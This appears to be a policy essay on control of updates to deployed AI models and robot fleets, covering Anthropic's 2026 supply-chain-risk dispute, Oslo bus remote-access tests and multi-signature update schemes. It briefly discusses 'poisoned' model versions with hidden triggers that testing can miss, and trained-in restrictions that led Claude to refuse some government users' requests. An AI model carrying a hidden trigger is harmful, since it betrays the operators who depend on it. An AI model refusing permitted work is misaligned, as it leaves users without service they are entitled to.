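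On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

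The government argued that a supplier able to influence its model could fail the military in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during fighting, and described the restrictions as an attempt to gain an "operational veto". The worry is serious in general, because an army that has built a model into its planning can't replace it quickly, and officers need to know beforehand whether it will do what they ask.

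The evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic held very little of the update authority over copies already on the Department's systems:

| Power | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing; it could not shut down a deployed model |
| Restrict | Set contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, and train a model before delivery to refuse some tasks |
| Revert | Nothing; it had no access to deployed models |
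| Install something new | Offer a new model, which cloud providers and the Department tested before approving it |

Anthropic also couldn't see the Department's prompts, so it had no direct way to tell whether the Department was keeping to the contract.

The government's argument changed as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. A week later his next declaration discussed only the risk from model updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were relying on the danger of a "poisoned" new version. Tests before deployment can miss a hidden trigger in any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the remaining question was whether the Department could trust Anthropic.

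On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit the law she was applying, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read that law as covering covert acts, not a position a company takes openly in contract talks. She noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Department remained free to buy from another supplier.

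The second designation stayed in force because the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend it. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that manipulation needs no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

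The majority relied on two facts: restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. The California ruling makes both look less alarming. It describes a refusal at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and says Anthropic then helped to resolve the problem. It also says Anthropic's chief executive had told the Department that the company did not object to the operation.

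According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the appeals court's majority addressed free speech and concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term. The majority reasoned that the Department had known Anthropic's views for years, had still awarded it a contract in July 2025, and acted only when the talks broke down. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did not reach the free speech question. She thought Congress had written the law against deceptive saboteurs, and objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Department finds unreasonable.

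On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

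Lin decided that the government could not treat this supplier in this way, and the appeals court decided that one law allowed the Department to exclude it. Neither court decided who ought to control a military AI system. Someone could accept the appeals ruling and still want suppliers to be able to refuse certain uses, or accept Lin's ruling and still want armies to avoid any supplier that sets such limits.

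That wider question depends partly on whether a supplier states its limits before the sale or can change the product secretly afterwards. A buyer that objects to the stated limits can go elsewhere. To guard against secret changes, it can hold the deployed copy itself, test every new version, keep the previous one ready and maintain a second supplier. The Department already had the first two protections. Their drawback is that a supplier that can't reach the deployed model can't repair it or stop its misuse. For safety purposes, the supplier is then in nearly the same position as a developer that has published its weights, except that it knows who holds the copy.

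### Suppliers in other countries

Many vehicle makers keep a connection to the vehicles they have sold. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, took two electric buses into a disused mine, where outside signals could not interfere, and tested what their makers could do remotely. Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, had direct access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, and could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive over-the-air updates.

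The tests showed what Yutong was able to do, but they are not evidence that it planned to do it. Any maker that can update a vehicle's essential software over the air has similar power, whatever country it is in. Oslo's case differs because Norwegian courts have less authority over a company in China, and the Chinese government could put pressure on the company.

Cutting the connection would remove the maker's power to stop the buses and its ability to repair them quickly. Ruter preferred to tighten its security requirements for new buses and to work on delaying incoming signals, so that it could inspect updates before they reached a bus. The maker would still write the software, but the operator would decide when to install it. Inspection may miss a well-hidden function, so Ruter should also try each update on one bus first.

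In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that bans companies from importing or selling new passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from suppliers with close enough ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. A ban doesn't require anyone to find a hidden function, but it reduces competition and doesn't stop an attacker from breaking into an American supplier's update server. The US rule also leaves out heavy vehicles, so it wouldn't have covered buses like Oslo's.

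The rule exempts software that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. A carmaker can therefore keep old Chinese code but cannot accept fixes from the firm that wrote it. The foreign supplier can no longer install updates, but the code's security holes will stay open unless another company learns it well enough to maintain it.

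### Requiring several signatures

An operator can also divide the power to install by making the machines demand more than one signature. In *k-of-n signing*, *n* parties each hold a key and a release needs signatures from at least *k* of them. The Update Framework supports rules of this kind. With three parties and a threshold of two, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer, the service company and an independent laboratory each create a secret key and store it on separate equipment.
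2. Each robot stores the three matching public keys and the rule that two signatures are necessary.
3. The manufacturer sends a new release to the other two. Each party tests it and, if satisfied, signs its hash.
4. The robot counts valid signatures from different keys and installs the release only if it finds at least two.
5. Changing the list of keys also takes two signatures. Otherwise a thief with one key could replace the others.

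Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance of getting control of each key in a given year, and each party is available 95 percent of the time when somebody needs its signature. If these failures are independent, the chance that attackers control at least two of three keys is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

and the chance that at least two parties are unavailable is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

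Requiring two of three parties to approve an update is better than giving one party the only key, because no party can misuse the authority alone and one party's absence doesn't prevent a repair. Requiring all three makes misuse even rarer, but one absent party can then block a repair.

Real parties share weaknesses, since they may keep their keys in the same brand of security device, rent servers from the same cloud company or answer to the same government. The right-hand columns below show the results if a fifth of each party's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, while each party's own risk stays at 1 and 5 percent.

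| Signatures needed | Misuse, independent | Unable to act, independent | Misuse, shared causes | Unable to act, shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% | 2.6% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.22% | 1.5% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 14% | 0.20% | 12.5% |

When a single event can compromise several keys, misuse becomes about seven times as likely under the two-of-three rule and 2,000 times as likely under the three-of-three rule. Requiring the third signature then adds almost no protection, because when two keys are stolen the third usually is too, and it still leaves the fleet without repairs an eighth of the time. An operator would do better to choose signers in different countries, with different equipment and staff, than to add more signers.

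Signatures also don't protect against a bad update that everyone approves in good faith. If the laboratory signs whatever passes the manufacturer's own tests, its signature adds no independent check. Any signer who relied on CrowdStrike's validator would have approved the company's faulty rules of July 2024.

### Should many be able to stop a fleet and few to change it?

A natural proposal is to let many parties stop a fleet but only a few change it. A wrong halt usually does less lasting damage than malicious software, and with more people watching, someone notices a fault sooner. The table partly supports this. If any one of three parties can stop the fleet, the chance that none of them can do so when necessary is about 0.01 percent, or 1 percent when their failures can share a cause.

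But each extra party that can halt the fleet gives attackers another way to shut the service down. If ten parties can each halt the whole fleet, and attackers have an independent 1 percent chance a year of taking over each one, the chance of a malicious halt is nearly 10 percent a year. The operator can reduce this risk by making a single party's halt expire after an hour unless a second party confirms it. Attackers would then need to take over two of the ten to keep the fleet stopped, which has a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year. They could still stop the fleet for an hour, or for several if the system accepts repeated orders from the same party, so a party whose halt goes unconfirmed should be unable to order another until somebody has investigated. The time limit must also be long enough to reach a second person at night.

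Many halts don't need to cover the whole fleet. A nurse should be able to stop the robot in front of her, and a hospital should be able to stop all the robots in its building. Someone who steals a hospital's password could then disrupt only that hospital.

The proposal also assumes that stopping is safe, which it often isn't for machines in traffic. A fire officer may need the cars to move away, and a stop button would make things worse. An outsider who sees a danger also rarely knows where every car is or who is inside. People outside the operating company should therefore be able to order a result, such as "take no new passengers" or "leave this street", and the operator should have prepared a safe way for the cars to carry it out.

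If stopping the fleet also stops updates, a saboteur can keep a security hole open by ordering halts, so a halted robot should still accept a properly signed repair. Giving many parties a veto over updates can also block repairs. If five parties must all agree and each is independently unavailable 5 percent of the time, a repair is blocked about 23 percent of the time.

Rollback changes the fleet but often has to happen as fast as a halt, so it fits neither half of the proposal. Each time the signers approve a new version, they can also check one older version for known security holes and sign it as the fallback. The service company can then switch to the fallback on its own, because two parties have already agreed that it is acceptable.

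With these changes, the powers might be divided as follows:

| Power | Who can use it alone | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The service company, manufacturer or regulator for the fleet; a hospital for its own robots | A fleet halt ends after an hour unless a second party confirms it |
| Restrict | Each party within its own area, such as a hospital in its building | Ends after a fixed time unless the regulator extends it |
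| Revert | The service company | Only to the fallback that two parties have signed |
| Install something new | Nobody | Two of three signatures |

This seems the best arrangement for machines that can hurt people. It suits a company like Waymo less well, because Waymo develops, owns and operates its cars, and signers from three of its departments would share most of their weaknesses. Waymo would need at least one signer from outside the company.

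### Emergencies, records and responsibility

Emergency rules can undo this division. If any one of the three parties can sign a new release alone by declaring an emergency, a thief with one key can do the same, and the chance of misuse rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. In an emergency, one party should be able to stop, restrict or revert the fleet, but new software should still need two signatures. If two parties are unavailable, the third can restrict the fleet to limit the harm until one of them returns.

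Governments want emergency powers too, and the two laws in Anthropic's dispute place some useful limits on them. Both require the official to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The law that the appeals court applied lets an agency delay notice to the supplier in urgent cases, but the agency must still give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. How well such limits work depends on who enforces them. Lin found only bare statements in the record that the Department had considered milder measures. She also found that the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, rather than from the intelligence official named in the regulations. The appeals court, however, was satisfied that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Anyone who orders a halt to someone else's fleet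 should likewise explain within a day or so why a restriction was not enough, and someone without a stake in the dispute should assess the risk.

Those reviews need a log that shows each machine's versions, who gave each order, when and why, and which machines failed to carry it out. The log should include refused and expired orders, since a series of failed attempts may be the first sign of a stolen password. A party that can't give orders should keep a copy, so that nobody can misuse update authority and then delete the evidence.

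Appeals must be fast to be useful. Anthropic waited more than six months from its designation to the appeals court's ruling. A robotaxi company that waited that long to overturn a mistaken ban could lose its business in a city, and a hospital could not leave its robots idle for a fraction of that time. When the danger is physical, the halt or restriction should stay in force during the appeal, and a first decision should come within days. In a dispute over contract terms, where nobody is in immediate danger, the supplier should normally get a hearing before any halt or restriction takes effect.

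Liability should follow control of updates. If the manufacturer has a repair ready and a hospital refuses it for a month, the hospital should be liable for harm the repair would have prevented. The manufacturer should be liable for the result if it alone can install repairs and doesn't write one. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can likewise be liable for a defect that comes from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, if updates are within its control.

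People who stop a fleet in good faith should not be blamed if the halt proves unnecessary. Suppose a nurse sees several robots behaving oddly and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a dangerous fault. Halting them costs £5,000 in late deliveries, while leaving a real fault alone would cost £500,000. She should press the stop button, because doing so prevents £50,000 of harm on average. But nine in ten such halts will prove unnecessary, and if the hospital blames staff for those, they will be reluctant to use the button.
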